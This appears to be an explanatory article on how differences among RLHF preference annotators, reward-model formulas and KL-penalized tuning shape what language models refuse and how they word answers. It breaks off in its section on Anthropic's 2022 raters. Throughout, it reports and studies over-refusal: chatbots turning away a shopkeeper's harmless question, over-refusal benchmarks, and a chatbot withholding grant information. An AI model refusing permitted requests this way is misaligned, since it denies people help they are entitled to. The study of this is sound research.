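# How differences among human preference annotators change what fine-tuned language models refuse and how they answer

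## How human comparisons train a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model trained on an enormous collection of documents to continue text. At that stage it can write fluently, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Developers add those habits afterwards, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and the developer tunes the model towards the kind of answer they chose.

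The people who judge the answers are called annotators, or raters. Some are paid contractors, and others are survey participants or ordinary users who click on the answer they like. One rater may consider a refusal responsible while another considers it useless, and the company that hired them may have told both which view to take. Such differences can affect what the finished chatbot refuses and how it words its other answers. The size of the effect depends on the steps between the rater's choice and the chatbot's answer.

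### A shopkeeper's question

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the May 2024 announcement of the company's written rules for model behavior, gives the example of a small shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal answer lists some common methods, while the non-ideal answer is "I can't help with that." OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could use the same list, but attributes this to human misuse rather than a fault in the model.

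*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the steps that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI tuned a pretrained model to imitate them. The tuned model then produced several answers to each of many prompts, and labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 two-way comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, meaning two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one.

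In a simple case, the shopkeeper's prompt has two candidate answers. Answer A lists the methods, and answer B declines. A rater picks A. The dataset records the prompt, both answers and her choice, but usually not her reasons.

The developer now trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

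P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the list scores one point above the refusal, the formula predicts that a rater will pick the list about 73% of the time, and this rises to 88% if the list leads by two points. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made, by minimizing the average of −log P over those choices.

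One choice about shoplifting has little effect on such a model. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts and had to generalize to questions that no rater had seen. A reward model can learn from any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, which might be the refusal itself, the length or a friendly opening. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, harmlessness, tone and format, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

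The model that will finally answer users is the policy. During tuning it writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximize was, in its simplest form,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

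where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π and π_start are the probabilities of that answer under the tuned model and the starting model, and β sets the price of drift. Without some such restraint, a policy can hit on answers that score well and that no rater would like. If the list has the higher score, the policy becomes more willing to help shopkeepers, and probably security guards and crime novelists too. Had the raters favored the refusal, the same process would have pushed the other way. (They needn't be unanimous: a divided vote can still produce a policy that nearly always does one thing.)

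Many developers leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as treating alignment as a classification problem. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with the change in the policy's log-probability for each answer, so the raters' choices matter no less than before.

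### What a rater cannot say

Raters can only choose from the answers they are shown. Suppose both candidates list shoplifting methods, one in bullet points and the other in a paragraph. The rater's choice then shows which format she prefers, but not whether she thinks a chatbot should answer such questions, even if she feels strongly about it. If both candidates refuse, she can at most pick the politer one. In the InstructGPT work, most of the candidates came from models already trained to imitate the contractors' sample answers, so that earlier training largely determined which answers raters could choose from.

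The rating form also limits what annotators can express. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, which made raters favor one answer even when they found both equally good. Nearly all developers then reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference.

### Where human variation enters

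Differences among people enter this process at four points, and the most obvious is the choice of raters. Someone who has worked in a shop may read the shopkeeper's question as routine, while someone who screens messages for crime may not. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. The people whose judgments make up a dataset are usually called the rater pool.

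Instructions can override much of raters' personal taste. A guideline to assume that users have legitimate purposes would lead nearly all raters to the same choice in the shopkeeper's case, and a guideline to prefer the safer answer when in doubt might lead them to the opposite choice. According to Lambert, labs and their data vendors agree on detailed instructions for every task, and outsiders normally never see them. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether a pattern in the ratings comes from the raters' convictions or from their instructions.

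Labels also depend on the preference criterion, the quality by which raters judge, so the same rater may label a pair of answers differently without any change in her values. If asked which answer is more helpful, our rater will choose the list. If asked which is more harmless, she may reasonably choose the refusal, because it gives a thief no information.

Developers also have to decide how to combine conflicting votes. When three raters split two to one, the developer can keep the majority's choice, discard the pair as ambiguous, train on all three votes, or build separate reward models for separate groups. This choice can skew the result, as can the rule researchers use to settle disagreements when they classify finished answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to classify answers to biology questions by how far they complied, and applied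 the most restrictive label whenever all three disagreed. That rule is defensible for a safety benchmark, but it can only push the measured refusals up.

### How much raters agree

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each go through 100 pairs like the shopkeeper's, and each picks the helpful answer 90 times and the refusal 10 times. They agree on 84 pairs, which sounds good. But two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa takes only the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

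kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two raters agree barely more than that. If each had split their choices evenly, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha instead uses disagreement. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, which in the example is 1 − 0.16/0.18, again about 0.11. Alpha works with any number of raters and with ordered labels, so a disagreement between "refused outright" and "helped fully" can count more than one between "refused outright" and "helped a little". Weidener and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

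Real data behave much like the toy case. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators who sorted answers into refusals, partial refusals and compliance agreed 95.8% of the time. Kappa was lower, at 0.84, because 86% of the answers were refusals, so much of the agreement would have occurred by chance. Agreement on partial refusals was only 49%. Choosing the better of two answers seems to be harder than sorting them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was 50%. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the raters were careless or held different standards.

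### What counts as a refusal

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts. Most developers want models to refuse harmful prompts, such as the 440 unsafe requests that *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) put to more than 50 models. Refusing a harmless prompt is called over-refusal. Cui and colleagues define it as failing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible, and the shopkeeper's question is one of their examples. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless questions that look dangerous at a glance, such as how best to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The unsafe questions are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless set.

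An evasive answer avoids the question without openly refusing or explaining why. The shopkeeper might get a paragraph about how seriously retailers take theft. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of Chinese models responding to politically sensitive prompts by changing the subject, leaving out information or substituting an official narrative.

Answer style covers an answer's length, formatting, tone, hedging and flattery, but not its content. Refusals also vary in style. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. When the models didn't comply, 90% of their answers said so explicitly and the rest only implied it. About 70% gave an ethical reason, and 55% offered to help with something else.

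Studies differ in how they classify answers that mix refusal and compliance. Xie and colleagues judge an answer by its content, so one that apologizes and then supplies what the user asked for counts as fulfilling the request, while one that opens with "Sure" and supplies nothing counts as a refusal. They also count gibberish as a refusal, so a model too weak to decode an encrypted request looks cautious. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has similar written rules. Röttger and colleagues put answers that first refuse and then help in a separate category, partial refusal. The same answer can therefore raise the refusal rate in one study and lower it in another.

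Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same biology prompts and measured strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. This yes-or-no measure misses responses that hedge but still help, which half of the 18 frontier models in the set often gave on the riskiest prompts.

### Counting refusals by machine

Reading every answer is slow, so researchers mostly count refusals automatically. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes the common methods: matching stock phrases, running a classifier trained to detect refusals, or asking a general-purpose language model (an "LLM judge"). Röttger and colleagues compared phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge with their own hand labels of answers to the 250 harmless questions.

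| Model | All refusals, by hand (partial ones alone) | All refusals, GPT-4 judge (partial ones alone) | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 59.6% (21.6%) | 36% (5.6%) | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 without it | 29.6% (15.6%) | 16% (3.6%) | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 18.8% (9.2%) | 9.6% (0.4%) | 15.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% (2%) | 6.4% (none) | 13.2% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation. The models rank in the same order in every column, but their rates differ, and partial refusals mostly disappear when GPT-4 is the judge.

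Word matching can flag answers wrongly and miss real refusals. It counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and every refusal registered as offensive because "can" appears in HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words. Misses are probably the bigger problem now. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The list was right about 93% of the answers it flagged, but it found only 56.4% of the refusals, mostly because models declined indirectly. Lists that rely on "sorry" are also outdated, because models now apologize less when they refuse. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026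 Li and colleagues found apologies in 0–4%.

However, Cui and colleagues found that refusal rates based on keyword counts came within 2.4 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge's for GPT-3.5 and within 1.2 for Llama 3. These older models may have relied more on stock phrases, and an overall rate can be accurate when false alarms and misses cancel out.

A trained classifier's performance depends on what it was trained to detect. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 agreed with Xie and colleagues' human labels at a kappa of 0.39, barely above keyword matching at 0.37. A small Mistral model they tuned on such labels reached 0.81, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.79. Detecting harm also differs from detecting refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that a later Llama Guard usually detected less over-refusal in tuned models than string matching did.

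LLM judges handle unusual wording better, but they have also had safety training and sometimes decline to judge. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the most dangerous answers in the XSTest study. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them when given identical prompts. LLM judges also tend to make mistakes on answers that people disagree about. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of automated judges with three human annotators on 50 answers. The panel disagreed with the human majority on five answers. It called all five refusals, and the annotators had split two to one on each.

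### Labels without raters

LLM judges and automatic rules now supply many of the training labels too. If a prompt asks for an answer in lowercase, Lambert explains, a program can check which candidate obeys and label the pair without a human rater. For questions like the shopkeeper's, somebody still has to decide what a good answer is, and that decision moves from the rater to whoever writes the rules or picks the judge. A later version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists categories of request that call for "refusal or safe completion". *SpecEval* (2025) used LLM judges to grade answers against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly using each company's own model to judge compliance with its rules.

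The choice of LLM judge can matter as much as the choice of human rater. When *Refusal Is Not Scored* gave refusals to four LLM judges in a test for bias, a Mistral model flagged at most 1.6% of them as harmful, while the smallest Gemma model flagged over 98% (it may flag nearly everything). The choice of judge can also affect which prompts count as harmful. Cui and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to decide which prompts were safe enough for an over-refusal test. They had also tried Claude 3 Opus but left it out because its verdicts were too conservative.

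## How training turns a divided vote into a one-sided policy

Most public preference datasets give one label per pair of answers, so an outsider can't tell whether the raters were unanimous or the chosen answer won by a single vote. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two of these datasets. They counted how often raters split, examined why, and tested whether a reward model scores two answers closer together when raters disagreed about them. On one dataset it didn't, and on the other the difference was small. Fine-tuning on the reward model's scores can then widen a narrow lead much further, so that a chatbot nearly always refuses a question even though its raters were almost evenly split on whether it should.

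### What raters disagree about

One of the datasets, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers and comes from the work behind *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Four people judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), which reuses the data, describes them as two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers, from a pool of 227. Each person could declare a tie or mark a slight or clear preference. The other dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers as that rater's preference.

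A pair counted as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. By that count, raters were divided on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

The published version of HelpSteer2 looks far more harmonious. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores at the start of the project and 0.791 at the end. Part of the gain came from clearer guidelines. The rest came from removing disagreement: the team kept only the three closest ratings out of as many as five, the vendor removed the work of raters who were often out of step, and a last filter dropped the tenth of the samples on which helpfulness scores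 still differed by more than two points. In all, about half of the annotations never reached the final dataset. (These kappas are for scores of single answers and Zhang's are for choices between two, so filtering doesn't explain the whole gap.)

Such filtering can help because a vote from a rater who misread the prompt trains the reward model on an error. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on the filtered data had the best score on a standard test of reward models in June 2024. But they acknowledge that some of the differences may have come from subjectivity or individual preference. Zhang and colleagues sorted divided pairs by cause to find out how much of the disagreement was error.

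| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | none |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | none |
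| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the divided pairs. Style was a much more common cause. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on six considerations, while another wrote 53 words saying it depends on the person. Raters who disagree about those two answers want different things from a chatbot, and neither side has made a mistake.

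In one disagreement over refusals, a user asked what concepts to put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response was a refusal, while the other called the question fascinating and discussed politics, sociology and psychology. Disagreements over whether to refuse or answer are rare in both datasets, but MultiPref raters often disagreed about which of two refusals was better. In one such case, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can be both privileged and oppressed, while the other apologized and corrected the premise. Zhang and colleagues count both as refusals, though a stricter definition might classify the first as an answer.

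HelpSteer2's empty cells probably reflect its prompts and instructions. More than 95% of its prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and its raters had instructions to flag unsafe content. MultiPref, by contrast, includes prompts from an Anthropic collection made largely to provoke harmful answers. The percentages are also rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 divided pairs from each dataset, and 5% of a sample that size is only a handful of pairs. When three of the researchers labeled 50 new pairs, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

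### Confident scores for contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models reflect such splits. They trained several on top of Llama 3 8B and ran them on about 500 unseen pairs from each dataset, using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between the two scores in each pair into a probability. A model that had learned the raters' disagreements would give a probability near 0.5 when raters were divided and a much higher one when they agreed.

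On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.786 for pairs on which raters agreed and 0.798 for pairs on which they were divided. The average was 0.820 for pairs where raters on both sides felt strongly. Majority labels leave out the losing votes, so the researchers also trained a model on every individual vote. This lowered average confidence to nearly the same level for both kinds of pairs, 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for divided ones.

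HelpSteer2 gave a milder result, with 0.751 for agreed pairs and 0.722 for divided ones. The models did give lower values to pairs that most raters had called a tie (0.663 on MultiPref). A plausible explanation is that reward models give similar scores to answers that resemble each other. A refusal and a full answer are very different, so their scores end up far apart, even though people can disagree sharply about which is better.

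Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked three annotators to estimate, for each of 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, then compared the average estimate with the prediction of a popular open reward model. The correlation was 0.802 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several acceptable ones. For prompts with several acceptable answers from datasets the model had never trained on, it was 0.251. The benchmark is a weak substitute for an actual vote because it rests on three people's guesses about the public. Outside chatbots, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that hate speech classifiers trained on majority labels are overconfident, and hypothesizes that reward models have the same fault.

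LLM judges are no better at recognizing a split. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used judging prompt led the judge to pick a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When raters were split between an answer that complied with a provocative prompt and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it favored the one that suggested professional help or another solution over one that just said it couldn't help. The researchers also searched a benchmark of real user requests for its 50 most divisive prompts. Some models complied and others refused on 21 of these, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever any reasonable person would object therefore loses points for it, even where many people would support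 that policy.

### From a slim majority to a near-certain refusal

Even if a reward model captured the split exactly, the policy could still end up one-sided because of how tuning uses the scores.

Take the shopkeeper's question again, with two possible answers, a list of shoplifting methods and a refusal. A share p of raters prefers the refusal. For the Bradley-Terry formula to reproduce that share, the scores must satisfy

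r_refuse − r_list = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If raters are evenly split the gap is zero, and if 55% prefer the refusal it is 0.2, which looks negligible. Tuning then maximizes the score minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually called the KL penalty after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. This problem has an exact solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take as their starting point. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

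π_start(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where β is the price of drift. Dividing the refusal's probability by the list's gives the odds of refusal, and everything the two have in common cancels out:

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to list and to refuse, the policy refuses as often as raters prefer a refusal. A weaker penalty, with β below 1, exaggerates the majority's preference. For example, the exponent is 10 when β is 0.1. The table gives the resulting refusal rate on this harmless question for a starting model that refuses half the time.

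| Raters who prefer the refusal | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% | about 0% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | about 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | about 100% |

A change in the rater pool can produce the whole swing from 12% to 88%. Suppose strict raters choose the refusal 80% of the time and lenient ones choose it 30% of the time. If 30% of the pool is strict, the share of votes for refusal is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. If half the pool is strict, the share is 0.55. Hiring from a somewhat different group therefore takes the company's chatbot from usually helping shopkeepers to usually turning them away, even though the instructions are the same and no rater has changed their mind. Near an even split at β = 0.1, each percentage point of votes moves the refusal rate by about ten points.

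The starting model's refusal rate also affects the result. At β = 0.1, a 55% vote for refusal raises the rate at which the model refuses the shopkeeper from 10% to only 45%, or from 1% to 7%. The trained model can therefore answer more often than it refuses even when most raters prefer refusal. But a somewhat larger majority, 61%, is enough to raise the refusal rate from 1% to about 50%.

With no penalty, a policy that only maximizes reward gives the majority's answer every time, however small the majority. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51% to 49% split, and they call the disappearance of the minority's answer "preference collapse". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty is weak, the objective itself favors a narrow set of answers, so a training run can successfully optimize that objective and still lose variety.

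DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives its implicit score for an answer as β log(π/π_start), and matching that score to a vote of p leads to the same odds as before. Taking a majority vote before training makes the policy even more one-sided. Suppose three raters judge every copy of the shopkeeper's pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of preferring the refusal, the majority prefers it for 57.5% of the copies. At β = 0.1, the refusal rate then rises from 88% to 95%.

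### Why real training departs from the formula

The calculation assumes that only two answers exist. A real model can refuse in many ways, and the exponential applies to each separately. At β = 0.1, if a polite refusal scores half a point above a blunt one, training multiplies its odds relative to the blunt one by about 150. A small preference for a certain tone can therefore make it the model's usual tone, and one very well-liked refusal can raise the overall refusal rate even if raters dislike most others. A third kind of answer, such as a list of warning signs that leaves out the methods, may beat both the original list and the refusal.

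It also assumes a calibrated reward model, one whose probabilities match the actual share of votes. The results on MultiPref suggest that this assumption understates how one-sided the policy becomes. With the average of 0.798 for divided pairs, β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the formula gives odds of around 900,000 to 1, though the average hides a lot of variation and these odds shouldn't be taken as typical. The error can also go the other way. A reward model scores the shopkeeper's refusal partly on what raters thought of refusals to burglars and bomb-makers, and may put it on the wrong side of zero however people voted on shoplifting.

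The formula describes a training run that reaches its optimum, but developers usually stop well before that. Xiao and colleagues say that stopping early, which OpenAI seems to have done, can reduce the distortion but not remove it, because training still optimizes for the same skewed target. A policy also learns only from answers it produces. If the starting model almost never refuses a certain kind of question, there may be no refusals for the reward model to score, and the raters' preference for them has no effect.

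Xiao and colleagues checked part of this on real models, Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT 1.3B. They drew two answers to a prompt at random and compared how likely the starting model was to produce each. One answer was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be the reason, since every additional word makes an exact answer less probable. After standard tuning at β = 1, Llama 2's preferences between such pairs differed from the reward model's by 2.23 on a measure where zero is a perfect match. Replacing the KL penalty with one that rewards variety reduced this to 1.57, and for OPT the figure fell from 1.16 to 0.68. In the Llama 2 runs at β = 0.1, the replacement also raised average answer length from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256.

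These measurements were made on tuned policies, so they are more valuable here than another result about reward models. However, they don't isolate refusals, and a mismatch between policy and reward model doesn't necessarily favor the majority. The swing from 12% to 88% has still been calculated rather than measured. It shows that a modest change in the rater pool can produce a drastic change in refusals, though the predicted direction is more trustworthy than the predicted size.

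### How a compromise can beat the majority's choice

With more than two candidate answers, pooled votes can produce a winner that most raters would have voted against. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain this through "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion she was told to apply, or a passing mood.

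They proved that a reward model trained on such pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater picks it over another candidate. With two candidates, this is an ordinary majority vote, but with three, an answer can lose to its main rival and still outrank it by beating a weak one by a wide margin.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the problem using five people choosing among three colors, and the same numbers can be applied to the shopkeeper example. The candidate responses are a plain list of shoplifting methods, the same list with a lecture about theft, and a refusal. Three raters rank the plain list first, the list with the lecture second, and the refusal last. The other two, who are more cautious, rank the list with the lecture first, the refusal second, and the plain list last.

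| Candidate | Votes against plain list | Votes against lecture | Votes against refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| List with lecture | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The plain list beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, but the lecture gets the most votes in total. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts the lecture about 0.3 points above the plain list. If the starting model is equally likely to give any of the three answers, tuning to the optimum at β = 0.1 produces a chatbot that lectures the shopkeeper about 95% of the time, even though 60% of the raters prefer the plain list to the lecture.

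The refusal had no chance of winning, but including it changed the result, because the plain list beats the lecture three to two when they are the only candidates. The choice of candidates, which depends mostly on the starting model, can therefore affect a result that seems to reflect only the raters' preferences. The three lenient raters could also make the plain list win by falsely ranking the refusal above the lecture. The totals would then be six for the plain list, five for the refusal and four for the lecture. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule gives raters an incentive to misreport in this way, although a contractor paid by the task has little reason to bother.

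According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Borda favors consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. For chatbots, this would favor answers that few people strongly dislike, possibly ones that open and close with a disclaimer. Whether that is bad depends on the question. A compromise that everyone finds acceptable has some merit, and if every rater prefers one answer to another, the less preferred answer can't be the Borda winner.

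Counting votes also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns from their votes to stop mentioning the grants. This spares the majority a minor annoyance but deprives some poorer students of information they need to afford college. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a rater who mildly prefers an answer and one who desperately needs it cast the same vote. If the differences among raters are random and affect every answer alike, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Disagreement between strict and lenient raters hardly fits that condition, because it concerns one particular kind of answer.

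The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that votes on randomly chosen pairs are unlimited and that the reward model can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a model whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that developers in practice have a sparse sample of comparisons and one network that must cover all prompts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding that RLHF does follow the pairwise majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Much preference data is collected this way, so the plain list might win after all. The Borda result is best read as a tendency in large pools of raters with many votes per question, and as a warning that "the raters preferred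 it" can be false even when nobody has tampered with the data.

### Two criteria in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context using a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Once a developer merges the two parts, the reward model gets no label showing which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on the mixture, then used them to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied with the request.

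The researchers trained the same base model on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels, or a mixture of the two. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the mixture. But the harmlessness model was worse at judging helpfulness. On ordinary prompts, it picked the answer raters found more helpful only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68.2% for the mixture and 72.6% for the helpfulness model. These rates describe how the models scored answers, and the researchers didn't tune a chatbot on those scores.

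They also had to change the data to get a clear effect. With the original labels, the reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behavior. It learned to judge those by harm and the rest by helpfulness. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, so the new labels added noise as well as conflict. The failed first attempt shows that a conflict between criteria does less damage if it is clear from the prompt which one applies. The damage should be worst for borderline prompts like the shopkeeper's.

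### Rewards as distributions

One way to represent disagreement among raters is to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for every answer. Instructions for gutting a fish might get a high mean and a low variance, while the list of shoplifting methods might get a similar mean but a high variance, because some raters find it useful and others find it alarming.

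Zhang and colleagues extended the idea. They also model the difference between two answers' scores as a bell curve, and sections of the curve correspond to the options on the rating form. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one. Training adjusts the means and variances until the areas under the curve match the proportions of raters who chose each option. This uses every vote, and a pair of answers with strong preferences on both sides gets a wide curve centered near zero.

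They judged the models by AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary model with majority labels scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, and their distributional model scored 0.615. The distributional model was just as good at predicting which answer raters preferred (66.4% against 66.3%). The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, scored 0.549 and was considerably less accurate at predicting preferences. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts how many raters will give each score from one to five reached 0.648. That is an improvement on a reward model that ignores disagreement, but anyone relying on it to find divided pairs would miss many of them and flag many agreed ones.

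Padmakumar and colleagues tried a simpler method that keeps the single score. Their training rule requires a wide gap between the two answers' scores when people would agree, and little or no gap when they would be split. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so they had Llama 3 70B simulate ten. The scores' correlation with estimated public preference rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed about the same on the others. They acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can stand in for a varied public.

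Zhang and colleagues suggest removing pairs with divisive answers from training or handling them separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead ranked answers by the low end of their range of scores, so that an answer some raters would strongly object to ranks lower even if its average score is high. With this rule, their best model favored the harmful answer to jailbreak prompts in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model trained on the same mixed labels, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But ranking by the worst case comes close to giving the strictest raters a veto, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons may not show how much help a shopkeeper would lose as a result.

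## Anthropic's 2022 data and the instruction against evasive answers

The preference data that Siththaranjan and colleagues relabeled is called HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". Anthropic collected it for an early chatbot, which dodged many sensitive questions. The company attributed this to raters rewarding evasive answers. In tests later in 2022, it told raters to prefer answers that engaged with the question, and the ranking of its chatbots changed. These tests don't show how the new instruction would change a chatbot's behavior, because the raters were only comparing finished chatbots, and Anthropic trained none of those chatbots on their choices.

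### Who the raters were

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited most raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, accepting only workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They didn't check whether the workers' choices agreed with anyone else's. They hired other raters by the hour through Upwork, a freelancing site. Eventually a core group of about 30 received regular work, while a larger group mostly did the tasks meant to provoke bad behavior.

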